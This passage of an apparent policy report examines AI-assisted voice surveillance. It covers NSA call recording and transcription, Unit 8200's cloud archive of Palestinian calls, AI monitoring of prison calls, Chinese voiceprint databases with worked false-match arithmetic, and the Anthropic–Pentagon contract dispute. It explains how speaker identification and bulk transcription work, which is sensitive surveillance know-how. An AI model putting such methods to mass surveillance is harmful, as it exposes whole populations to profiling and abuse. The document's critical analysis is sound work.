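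The NSA's public response did not address the details. The Washington Times (2014) quotes a spokesman saying the agency's operations "must be strictly conducted under the rule of law". But American law restricts this kind of recording very little. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad, and the executive order that governs most overseas collection doesn't require a judge's approval. In January 2014 President Barack Obama limited the use of signals intelligence collected in bulk to six purposes, including counterterrorism and fighting transnational crime, but this did not stop the NSA from making the recordings.

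The Post withheld the name of the country at the government's request. Two months later The Intercept, an American news site, identified the Bahamas as a place where the NSA recorded nearly all mobile calls, and WikiLeaks named Afghanistan as another. The documents described operations in the Bahamas against drug traffickers and people smugglers. There is better evidence from Afghanistan that the recordings were useful. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that they had been the most important source of warning for Americans there, and that the Afghan government shut the programme down the day after the disclosure. Clapper had an obvious interest in emphasising the harm from leaks, but it's easy to believe that recording every call in a war zone would sometimes reveal an attack.

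In *MYSTIC* (2014), Schneier pointed out that the NSA could extend the 30-day limit whenever it liked, or as storage grew. The limit resembled ShotSpotter's in that respect, but the people the NSA recorded didn't know it existed.

### Automatic transcription at the NSA

In May 2015, The Intercept published more of Snowden's documents, which described software that turned calls into rough transcripts. The software also stored the sounds of the words, so analysts could search for a name even if the software couldn't spell it. According to Democracy Now!, NSA analysts had congratulated themselves on creating "Google for Voice" nearly a decade earlier. The agency seems to have used the software mostly on calls in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico, and on international news.

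Thomas Drake, who worked at the NSA until 2008, described a big push after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to make the agency's recordings more useful. "There weren't enough ears," he said, according to ZNetwork's copy of the article. He said the transcripts were imperfect but could be searched. This describes their accuracy only roughly, and software for transcribing phone calls made far more mistakes then than Microsoft's did in 2016. But the CHiME-8 summaries suggested that even poor transcripts can be good enough for finding the right recording.

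Benton Institute's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* says the article shows that the NSA had "entered the era of bulk listening". This probably overstates the evidence. The documents show that the agency could transcribe calls in bulk, but not how many it transcribed or whether it ran the software on everything in MYSTIC's buffer.

Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* quotes Jennifer Granick, a lawyer then at Stanford, asking, "How would we ever know if they change the policy?" Researchers can watch a smart speaker's network traffic for signs that it has started to upload more audio. They have no comparable way to detect when an agency starts transcribing calls it has already recorded, because transcription doesn't change anything on the caller's phone or network.

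### Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls

Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, went from storing the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects to storing those of millions. The main account is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (6 August 2025), a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call and The Guardian. It draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that The Guardian obtained.

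Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the unit, became interested in wider surveillance in 2015, after a wave of stabbings. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, and Sariel wrote that some might not have planned an attack even a day beforehand. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". Such attackers are a serious argument for mass capture, because agencies can't choose to wiretap someone nobody suspects. But the calls of someone who hasn't yet decided to attack may contain no sign of an attack.

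Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. By early 2022 engineers from both organisations were building a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

According to several sources, "a million calls an hour" was the project's goal, which it may not have achieved. The figure of 11,500 terabytes covers all the Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands in July 2025, and the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. That amount equals roughly 200 million hours of audio if all of it was uncompressed phone audio, which takes up about 58 megabytes an hour.

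The goal was nevertheless realistic. About 5.5 million Palestinians live in the West Bank and Gaza, so a million calls an hour would be more than four a day per person. If the calls averaged two minutes, a month of them would take up about 1,400 terabytes, an eighth of the data the military stored on the Dutch servers. The unit typically kept recordings for about a month, and longer when it wanted to, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*, which relies on The Guardian's reporting.

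### How officers search the calls

The Israeli military uses Azure to compile calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates, according to an Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025). An Israeli intelligence officer described being able to search for particular terms, or pick out a conversation between two people from a 50-page document. The software could also find conversations in which people gave each other directions, and the military could compare these with its own targeting systems to work out a location.

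Unit 8200 had smaller language models for transcribing spoken Arabic, translating it into Hebrew and searching for keywords. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, from March 2025, reports that one model searched for words that suggested "troublemaking", while others helped the army to find people who expressed anger at the occupation. Commanders in the West Bank could now choose whom to arrest from the translated material themselves, without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. Sources said that this had made arrests much more frequent, and one said that a division commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

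The shortage of translators had therefore limited arrests as well as listening. The sources gave no figures showing how much of the increase was due to the software, and the army was making many more arrests after October 2023 anyway.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the stored calls to plan air strikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Other sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. All these sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims. The account of arrests is fairly credible because it came from people inside the system and is consistent with older testimony. In 2014 a group of Unit 8200 reservists said publicly that they had collected details of Palestinians' debts, illnesses and sexual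 orientation to use for blackmail. This kind of abuse began before the language models, but a larger archive exposes many more people to it.

The Israeli military told the reporters that it follows international law in countering terrorism, and that it uses technology through a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

### Ordinary conversation as training data

The same March 2025 investigation found that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on intercepted conversations. Commercial models handled the standard Arabic of newspapers well but struggled with spoken dialects, which rarely appear in writing online. One source said the unit had trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The words probably weren't all from speech, but if they were, they would amount to about 11 million hours of talk at 9,000 words an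 hour.

The unit wanted a system that could answer questions about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. It was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the model had gone into use. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. Ori Goshen, a founder of the company, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. But the intelligence sources were less worried about accuracy than about the number of arrests. The army can hold Palestinians without charge for renewable six-month periods, and sources said that a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone. A more accurate model would not help much if the army needs so little evidence.

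A security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they were waiting outside a school. The call was worthless as intelligence but "gold" for training AI. If an agency can train on any conversation, it has a reason to keep them all. This undermines the usual argument for minimization, which is that investigators should delete irrelevant talk because they have no use for it.

### Microsoft's review and withdrawal

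In May, before the archive became public, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had reviewed its Israeli contracts, interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken Microsoft's terms. When the August investigation appeared, the company said it had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity. A spokesperson added that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

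On 25 September 2025 the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that this review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's reporting, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The findings are hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

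Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the stored files, because the company promises its customers privacy. They examined invoices, internal documents and messages instead, so the review could not directly confirm that the files contained phone calls. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The company's terms had prohibited mass surveillance all along, but Microsoft enforced them against the unit only after a leak.

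The effect on the surveillance was probably small. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit would move to another cloud provider, said to be Amazon, and that analysts expected a temporary loss of efficiency at most. Microsoft did not announce that the unit had to delete the recordings. One person familiar with the project had told +972 Magazine that using Microsoft's cloud cost significantly more than buying servers would have, so the unit could buy its own if every cloud company refused.

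Microsoft's head in Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether the Israeli office had been open about the defence ministry's use of Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several other managers also left. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that some employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists there.

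In June 2026 Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The findings had not changed since September. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how it applies its policies, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It did not say which services it had disabled, and it still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to the ministry.

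Human Rights Watch (2025) considers the surveillance of Palestinians instrumental to the crimes against humanity of apartheid and persecution, an accusation that Israel rejects. In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal that would have made the company assess how well its human rights checks worked. In May 2026 EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to do more by publishing its findings and suspending any business tied to serious abuses. The June summary only outlined the findings.

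Globes reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. Those companies are believed to have agreed to terms that make it difficult for them to cancel. If so, Microsoft's withdrawal moved the work to suppliers with less power to stop it. AI companies that set limits in their contracts face a similar problem when a government can buy from a rival.

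### Prison calls in the United States

American prisons and jails record nearly all prisoners' calls except those to lawyers. An automated message warns both people, and courts generally treat continuing to talk as consent. This consent is weak, since a prisoner often has no other practical way to talk to family.

Contractors provide the phone service and, increasingly, the software that monitors it. LEO Technologies sells a system called Verus, which transcribes calls with Amazon's speech recognition and searches them for keywords. Securus Technologies began building AI tools from its large store of recordings in 2023, according to Business of Tech (2025), and trains models for particular states and counties. It trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Scripps News reports that Securus's system had been in early use for a year and could monitor phone calls, video calls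 and texts in real time. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, said it could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

A language model should miss fewer threats made in slang than a keyword search does, and flag fewer harmless conversations, such as those about kitchen knives, but it can still misinterpret what people mean. Someone who says "I'll kill him" about a brother who forgot to send money is usually just annoyed. Human reviewers can catch some of these mistakes if they listen to the whole call and understand how the speakers normally talk.

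Securus credits its monitoring with helping to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, but it gave MIT Technology Review, which first reported on the model, no example of a case that only the AI had uncovered. Prosecutors have used recorded jail calls as evidence for decades, so recording clearly helps to solve some crimes, but the AI's added value is much less certain. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how many calls the software flagged, how many of those led to a confirmed crime, and how many crimes it missed.

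Transcription errors also affect some prisoners more than others. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested speech recognition from five companies, including Amazon, and found an average word error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Newer software is better, but such a gap matters especially in prisons, where Black Americans are heavily over-represented.

Recording calls to lawyers is a more serious failure. In 2015 The Intercept obtained hacked records of more than 70 million Securus calls and found at least 14,000 recorded conversations between prisoners and lawyers. Securus responded that it had seen no evidence of lawyers' calls being recorded without the knowledge and consent of both sides. These systems are usually set not to record listed lawyers' numbers, so a call from a lawyer's unlisted mobile may be recorded. Staff who had to choose which calls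 to play might never have heard such a recording, but software that analyses every call will process it.

Prisoners and their families may also pay for the monitoring. Prison Phone Justice quotes Bianca Tylek, head of the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, as saying Securus was "actually charging them while collecting their data". In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the price of these calls, barred companies from including most surveillance costs in their rates. It postponed the change in June 2025 and voted that October for higher price limits that let companies recover recording and monitoring costs. If the people being recorded cover the cost, a prison has little financial reason to check whether the monitoring works.

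Prisons have also used Verus for purposes that have little to do with crime. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, LEO Technologies promoted it as a way to find prisoners who talked about symptoms, which could benefit those who were sick. Documents that journalists obtained in 2021 showed that officials in Calhoun County, Alabama, had used it to look for calls in which prisoners described the jail as clean. These private conversations could help the county defend itself against lawsuits by serving as evidence against other prisoners' complaints.

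### Weak rights and new uses for old calls

The three cases involve very different governments and purposes, but the people being recorded all have unusually little power to object.

| | NSA | Unit 8200 | American prisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose calls | Everyone's in certain foreign countries | Palestinians' in the West Bank and Gaza | Prisoners' and those of the people they phone |
| Why they have little protection | The Constitution mostly doesn't cover foreigners abroad | Israel's limits on surveillance mainly protect its citizens | Courts treat staying on the line as consent |
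| How long the operator keeps calls | 30 days, longer for excerpts | About a month, longer if needed | Often years |
| Known further uses | Drug and smuggling investigations | Finding grounds for arrest, training a language model | Health monitoring, defending lawsuits, training a language model |

The fate of a separate NSA programme suggests that these differences in power matter. Snowden revealed in 2013 that the agency had been collecting Americans' call records in bulk, which showed who had phoned whom and for how long, but not what anyone said. Congress voted to end that programme in 2015, but passed no similar law to stop the NSA from recording the full content of foreigners' calls, which is much more intrusive. The Bahamians had no representatives in Congress, just as Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza have none in the Israeli parliament.

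Storing calls before deciding how to search them also weakens any original consent or legal approval. A prisoner in Texas who heard the warning in 2018 had no reason to expect that the call would help train a commercial language model. On the narrow reading of *Turk*, the Wiretap Act may not require new consent. Contractors have also used old calls to build voiceprints.

A deletion deadline would restrict some of these uses, but only if it also covered the transcripts and models made from the recordings.

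## Voiceprint databases and police microphones in China

Police usually have a good idea of who is on a call from the phone number, but a street microphone records voices without names. Software can identify a speaker whose voiceprint police already have. Chinese police have been building a national voiceprint database since 2012, and police in at least one city have tried to buy street recorders that would add to it. The usefulness of such a database depends mostly on how often the software picks the wrong person.

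### How software recognises a voice

1. A neural network turns a stretch of speech into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Its training rewards it for giving similar vectors to recordings of the same person and different vectors to recordings of different people.
2. A program compares two vectors, usually by the angle between them:

   similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If it is above a chosen threshold, the program reports a match.

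Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, but more misses, in which it fails to recognise the right person. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common.

To identify a voice on a recording, police have to compare it with the voice of every person in their database. This gives them many more chances of a false match than a bank has when it compares a caller's voice with that of one customer.

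### One voice against a million people

Suppose police have a recording of the friend in the café and compare her voice with 1,000,000 enrolled people.

expected false matches = people in the database × false match rate

Even a false match rate of 0.01 percent would give police about 100 wrong candidates. If the friend is enrolled and the software recognises her, she is one of about 101 names. If she isn't enrolled, every name is wrong, and police can't tell from the list which is the case. They can rank the candidates by similarity, but a stranger may come first.

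Police could use other information to shorten the list, for example by comparing her voice only with enrolled people whose phones were near the café, or with a short watchlist. The last column is for a poorer recording, with an assumed false match rate of 1 percent.

| People compared | Number | Wrong candidates at 0.01% | Wrong candidates at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the database | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
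| Those whose phones were nearby | 2,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| A watchlist | 50 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

A voice search is therefore much more dangerous when police can combine it with location records. The real improvement in accuracy would be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because people who live near each other often share an accent, and software is more likely to confuse similar voices.

A watchlist also becomes less precise when police check everybody against it. If a city's microphones picked up 1,000,000 voices a day and software compared each with 50 wanted people, it would make 50 million comparisons and raise about 5,000 false alerts a day. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. A million voiceprints, each stored as 256 numbers, take up about one gigabyte, and an ordinary laptop can search them in about a second.

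### Accuracy with short, distant and overlapping speech

The best published results come from easy recordings. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.14 percent on a standard test of celebrity speech clips. They tested 18 publicly available systems on 26 sets of recordings, chosen to cover problems such as distance, background noise and unfamiliar accents. The best system averaged an equal error rate of 9.96 percent.

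The table gives the average for all 18 systems under easier and harder conditions. A few of the systems are quite weak, which raises the averages.

| Recordings | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, mostly in English | 4.7% (3 seconds of speech) | 31.2% (half a second) |
| Chinese celebrities | 15.6% (3 seconds) | 36.1% (half a second) |
| Chinese office meetings | 4.8% (light overlap) | 17.6% (heavy overlap) |
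| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 14.8% (light overlap) | 30.0% (heavy overlap) |

The friend's ten-word remark lasts about four seconds, so its length would not be the main difficulty. Training can also make software better at recognising speakers from short clips. *DAME* (2026) describes a system whose equal error rate rose from about 1 percent on full recordings to 4.3 percent on one-second clips. A different training method reduced the rate on one-second clips to 3.3 percent.

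Police searching a large database would use a much stricter threshold than the one that gives the equal error rate. Shangguan and colleagues did not report misses at a false match rate of 0.01 percent, but their results imply a minimum. For each system they also calculated the lowest possible value of

miss rate + 19 × false match rate

at any threshold. The best system averaged 0.361 across the different conditions. At a false match rate of 0.01 percent, the second term is only 0.0019, so the system must miss at least 36 percent of true matches on average. In the million-person search, police would get 100 wrong names, and more than a third of the time the right name would be missing even if the speaker was enrolled.

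Chinese police software may do better on Chinese voices than these public systems. Shangguan and colleagues compared two systems of the same family, one trained on Chinese speakers and the other on mostly English-speaking celebrities. The system trained on Chinese speakers had an equal error rate of 16.9 percent on recordings from different genres of Chinese media, against 29.6 percent for the other, but it did worse on noisy recordings. A company with many police recordings could train its software for the conditions its customers face.

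### What Human Rights Watch found in 2017

Human Rights Watch (2017) pieced together an account of the national voiceprint database from tender documents, police reports and company websites. The Ministry of Public Security began building the database in 2012 and chose the eastern province of Anhui as one of the pilot areas. By 2015, police there had collected 70,000 voice samples. That was only about 0.1 percent of the province's population, and far fewer than the billion faces and the DNA samples from 40 million people in national police databases. But searching a smaller database produces fewer false matches. At a false match rate of 0.01 percent, a search of 70,000 people would produce seven wrong candidates.

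Police linked each sample to the person's national identity number, and through it to records such as home address, ethnicity and hotel stays. They took voice samples along with fingerprints and DNA, and not only from people suspected of serious crimes. A police station in Anhui reported sampling migrant workers to "grasp the actual situation" of the migrant population. Police in Zhengzhou sampled Uyghur migrants, members of a mostly Muslim ethnic minority. In Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, people had to give a voice sample to get a passport. These practices make it hard to accept that the database was only for solving particular crimes, the purpose given in articles by scientists who led its development.

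The main supplier was iFlytek, an Anhui company that, according to Human Rights Watch, produced 80 percent of the speech recognition technology in China. The company said on its website that it had helped the ministry build the database. Police in Anhui and Xinjiang bought its equipment for collecting voice samples. Its commercial products had 890 million users, and its privacy policy allowed it to disclose their data when government departments demanded it. Human Rights Watch could not establish how much of this data iFlytek shared with the police.

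iFlytek and a telephone company also supplied a pilot system that scanned phone calls in Anhui for wanted voices. The Chinese news site The Paper described a woman in the city of Huainan who was about to transfer money to a scammer when the system recognised the scammer's voice and police cut off the call. This is a good use of the technology, but one successful case reveals nothing about how many innocent calls it flagged. An expert told Human Rights Watch that such a system could follow at most 50 phone lines at once to find one voice. That limit reflected the technology of 2017 and is probably long out of date.

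Human Rights Watch wrote to iFlytek in August 2017 and got no answer. The company also ignored questions about the findings from two New York Times reporters, according to their article *China’s A.I. Advances Help Its Tech Industry, and State Security* (Mozur and Bradsher, 2017). It has since advertised the technology. In January 2020, Biometric Update's *iFLyTek develops voice recognition for law enforcement* reported that the company planned to introduce it across the country in the coming years to fight phone scams.

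### The recorders that Zhongshan's police wanted

In 2022 the New York Times examined more than 100,000 Chinese government bidding documents collected by the online magazine ChinaFile. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that police in Zhongshan, a city in southeast China, wanted devices that could record sound from at least 300 feet around their cameras. Software would analyse the voices and add them to a database. The police said combining voice and face recognition would help them find suspects faster. The Ministry of Public Security and five local police departments named in the investigation did not respond to the newspaper.

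Three hundred feet is about 91 metres. By the open-air formula given earlier, ordinary speech at that distance would be about 19 decibels below the background noise on a quiet night and 39 below that of a busy street. It would take about 80 ideal microphones to raise the voice to the level of the night-time noise, and more than 8,000 to match the street noise. A recorder could meet the requirement by picking up a car horn from 91 metres, but it couldn't pick up ordinary conversation at that distance well enough to identify anyone. Even if it could do so within ten metres, it would cover only about 1 percent of the circle the police specified.

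The plan is more plausible indoors. Qian and colleagues found that police also wanted face recognition cameras inside residential buildings, karaoke lounges and hotels, where a microphone might be two or three metres from people's mouths. A camera that recognises a face could also label the person's voice, so police could add people to a voiceprint database without asking them for a sample. If several people were talking, the software would have to detect whose lips were moving, as the best CHiME-9 systems do. The voiceprint would mainly help police identify the same person later on an anonymous phone call, since the camera would already have identified them in the lobby.

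### What police bought and what works

Procurement documents are much better evidence of what officials want than of what they have. ChinaFile explains that Chinese agencies publish separate notices at each stage, from the first request to the winning bid. Even a winning bid shows only that a supplier promised to deliver something. ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 notices published up to May 2020 and judged that coordination between the resulting systems was "partial at best, its efficacy uncertain". The New York Times called the technologies in the documents it reviewed "largely unproven", in an article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

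| System | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Voice samples taken by police | Purchases, police reports and 70,000 samples in Anhui | Official reports of solved cases; plausible for clear recordings |
| Scanning phone calls for wanted voices | A pilot in Anhui | One reported success, no error rates |
| Recorders around cameras in Zhongshan | A request for bids | None; implausible at 300 feet |
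| Software that analyses emergency calls | A description by iFlytek | The company's word |

The last row comes from a more recent New York Times article, *China’s security state sells an AI dream*. Fang Ce, who runs iFlytek's police business, said the software could infer that callers were talking about a crime even if they spoke indirectly. He also said that its speech model supported 202 Chinese dialects "for our national security", and that the company worked "in limited ways" with police in minority areas to protect their languages. In October 2019, the United States restricted exports to iFlytek over its alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, according to SpyLedger, a website that tracks surveillance companies.

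The newest evidence is mostly about understanding speech. A December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, warned that China was developing language models to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, including in audio (Korea JoongAng Daily (2025)). With such models, police could search for an opinion first and then use the existing voice databases to identify the speaker. The institute also reported that Venezuela had signed an agreement with iFlytek in 2025 to use its technology in government systems, according to Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns* (2026). The agreement doesn't show that Venezuela has bought voice identification.

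### Chinese law on voice data

China has recently written detailed rules for cameras and faces but not for microphones and voices. The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) require operators of public camera systems to put up signs, register the systems with the police and keep images for at least 30 days. They ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms and wherever a camera could be used to eavesdrop on private matters, but set no rules for separate sound recorders. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) deal with facial information.

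China's general data protection law of 2021 covers voiceprints and treats biometric data as sensitive. It allows equipment that identifies people in public places only where public security requires it, and only if signs are posted. But government bodies usually don't need consent to process personal data for their legal duties, and police who want street recorders can easily describe them as necessary for public security. The EU's ban on live voice recognition by police in public places has exceptions but is a much firmer limit.

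Police powers to collect biometric data have meanwhile grown. In 2017 Human Rights Watch pointed out that police were taking biometric data over minor offences although Chinese law did not authorise it. NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China* records that the legislature revised the relevant law in June 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Police may now take pictures, fingerprints, blood, urine and other biological samples in minor cases with the approval of a department head. They need consent from victims but not from suspects. The East is Read's *Law professors attempt to push back expansion of police powers* reports that legislators added the requirement for victims' consent in the second draft.

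The law doesn't mention voices, so it's unclear whether a voiceprint counts as a biological sample. It forbids police to sell the data or use it for anything unrelated to public order or crime, but they can still search a sample from a minor case in every later investigation. In serious cases, police can also tap phones with a supervisor's approval and no court warrant, so the same organisation can collect both the voiceprints and the calls to compare them with.

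### Voice identification elsewhere

Interpol, the international police organisation, took part in a 2014–2018 project to identify unknown voices. The project involved 19 partners, according to INTERPOL's *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)*. The Intercept (2018) put the cost at about €10 million and raised privacy concerns. Police would upload a recording in any language and search a shared database for a match. The system combined voice comparison with estimates of the speaker's gender, age, language and accent. These estimates narrow the search less than location does, because they come from the same voice as the vector, which already reflects much of the same information.

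British and Portuguese police demonstrated the system in November 2017 on social media recordings and lawfully intercepted calls. INTERPOL's *SIIP* (2017) calls the test a success, but a demonstration does not measure how often the system would identify the wrong person. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* counts the project's ethics board among its "substantial safeguards". The board stopped work about two months after the project ended, so it could not oversee later police use of the technology.

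The United States is also moving towards collecting more voice data. In November 2025 the Department of Homeland Security proposed adding voice recognition to the biometric data it takes from immigrants, and extending collection to some US citizens and to children under 14 (Vanderbilt University, *DHS Proposes Significant Expansion of Biometric Data Collection and Use*, 2025). In October 2026 its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was seeking a system to identify the voices of detainees and of the people outside who talk to them (Kimery, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, 2026). Like Zhongshan's, this is only a request, but it is much more realistic because the callers speak directly into a phone, and detention records and phone numbers would narrow the software's choice to a few people.

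## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance

Governments buy much of their speech-analysis software from private companies, which can try to limit its use. The most prominent attempt led to a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic refused to drop a contract term that banned the mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

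### Amodei's claim about public conversation

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that it "would likely not be unconstitutional" for the US government to record all public conversations. He wrote that sorting through so much talk used to be too difficult, but with AI "it could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated" to show the attitudes and loyalties of many or most citizens. In a New York Times interview on 12 February, he went further, saying that recording every conversation in public spaces isn't illegal because people have no right to privacy there.

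The essay's version is defensible for loud talk, but the interview's version is too broad because the Wiretap Act can protect people who speak quietly in public, as the San Mateo courthouse ruling shows.

Amodei makes the same point about labour as Schneier, and it is about as sound. He acknowledges in his essay that capturing in-person talk depends on whether "recording devices can be built or commandeered". That condition is hard to meet because microphones above a street pick up speech so badly.

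### How the contract dispute escalated

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, told EconTalk (2026) that the first agreement for classified work ruled out domestic mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. The Trump administration accepted very similar terms when it expanded the work in mid-2025, in a deal worth up to $200 million.

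That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three months of polite emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The second argument applies easily to recorded talk, because a model that searches a city's conversations for one suspect has to process everyone else's and might report things nobody asked about.

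On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

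The formal designations, dated 3 March, were narrower and excluded Claude from military systems and from contractors' work on them. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied such a designation to an American company before. On 4 March, just after the government had declared Anthropic a threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

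NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, and the dispute was mostly about who decides how Claude may be used.

OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement for classified work. Ball said that its terms lacked the protections Anthropic had wanted and relied on technical safeguards that would let the model recognise and refuse requests for mass surveillance. OpenAI announced soon afterwards that it would add wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" could exclude much microphone recording from the restriction, because an operator who stores conversations while listening for something else can say that they were collected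 incidentally.

### The conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, as its appeal brief explains (Anthropic, 2026). The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A procurement law for sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
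| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The government, by 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The designation did not violate free speech |
| Security risk | No articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting against it. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

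In April, the appeals court had already declined to suspend the other designation. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for its conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

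Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations, and Lin's was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act, although the wider measures against Anthropic were unlawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

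### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

In the four-page memo that set out the government's original argument, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

The record contradicts most of this. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what anyone asks it. Updating Claude means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test first. The government has since backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access.

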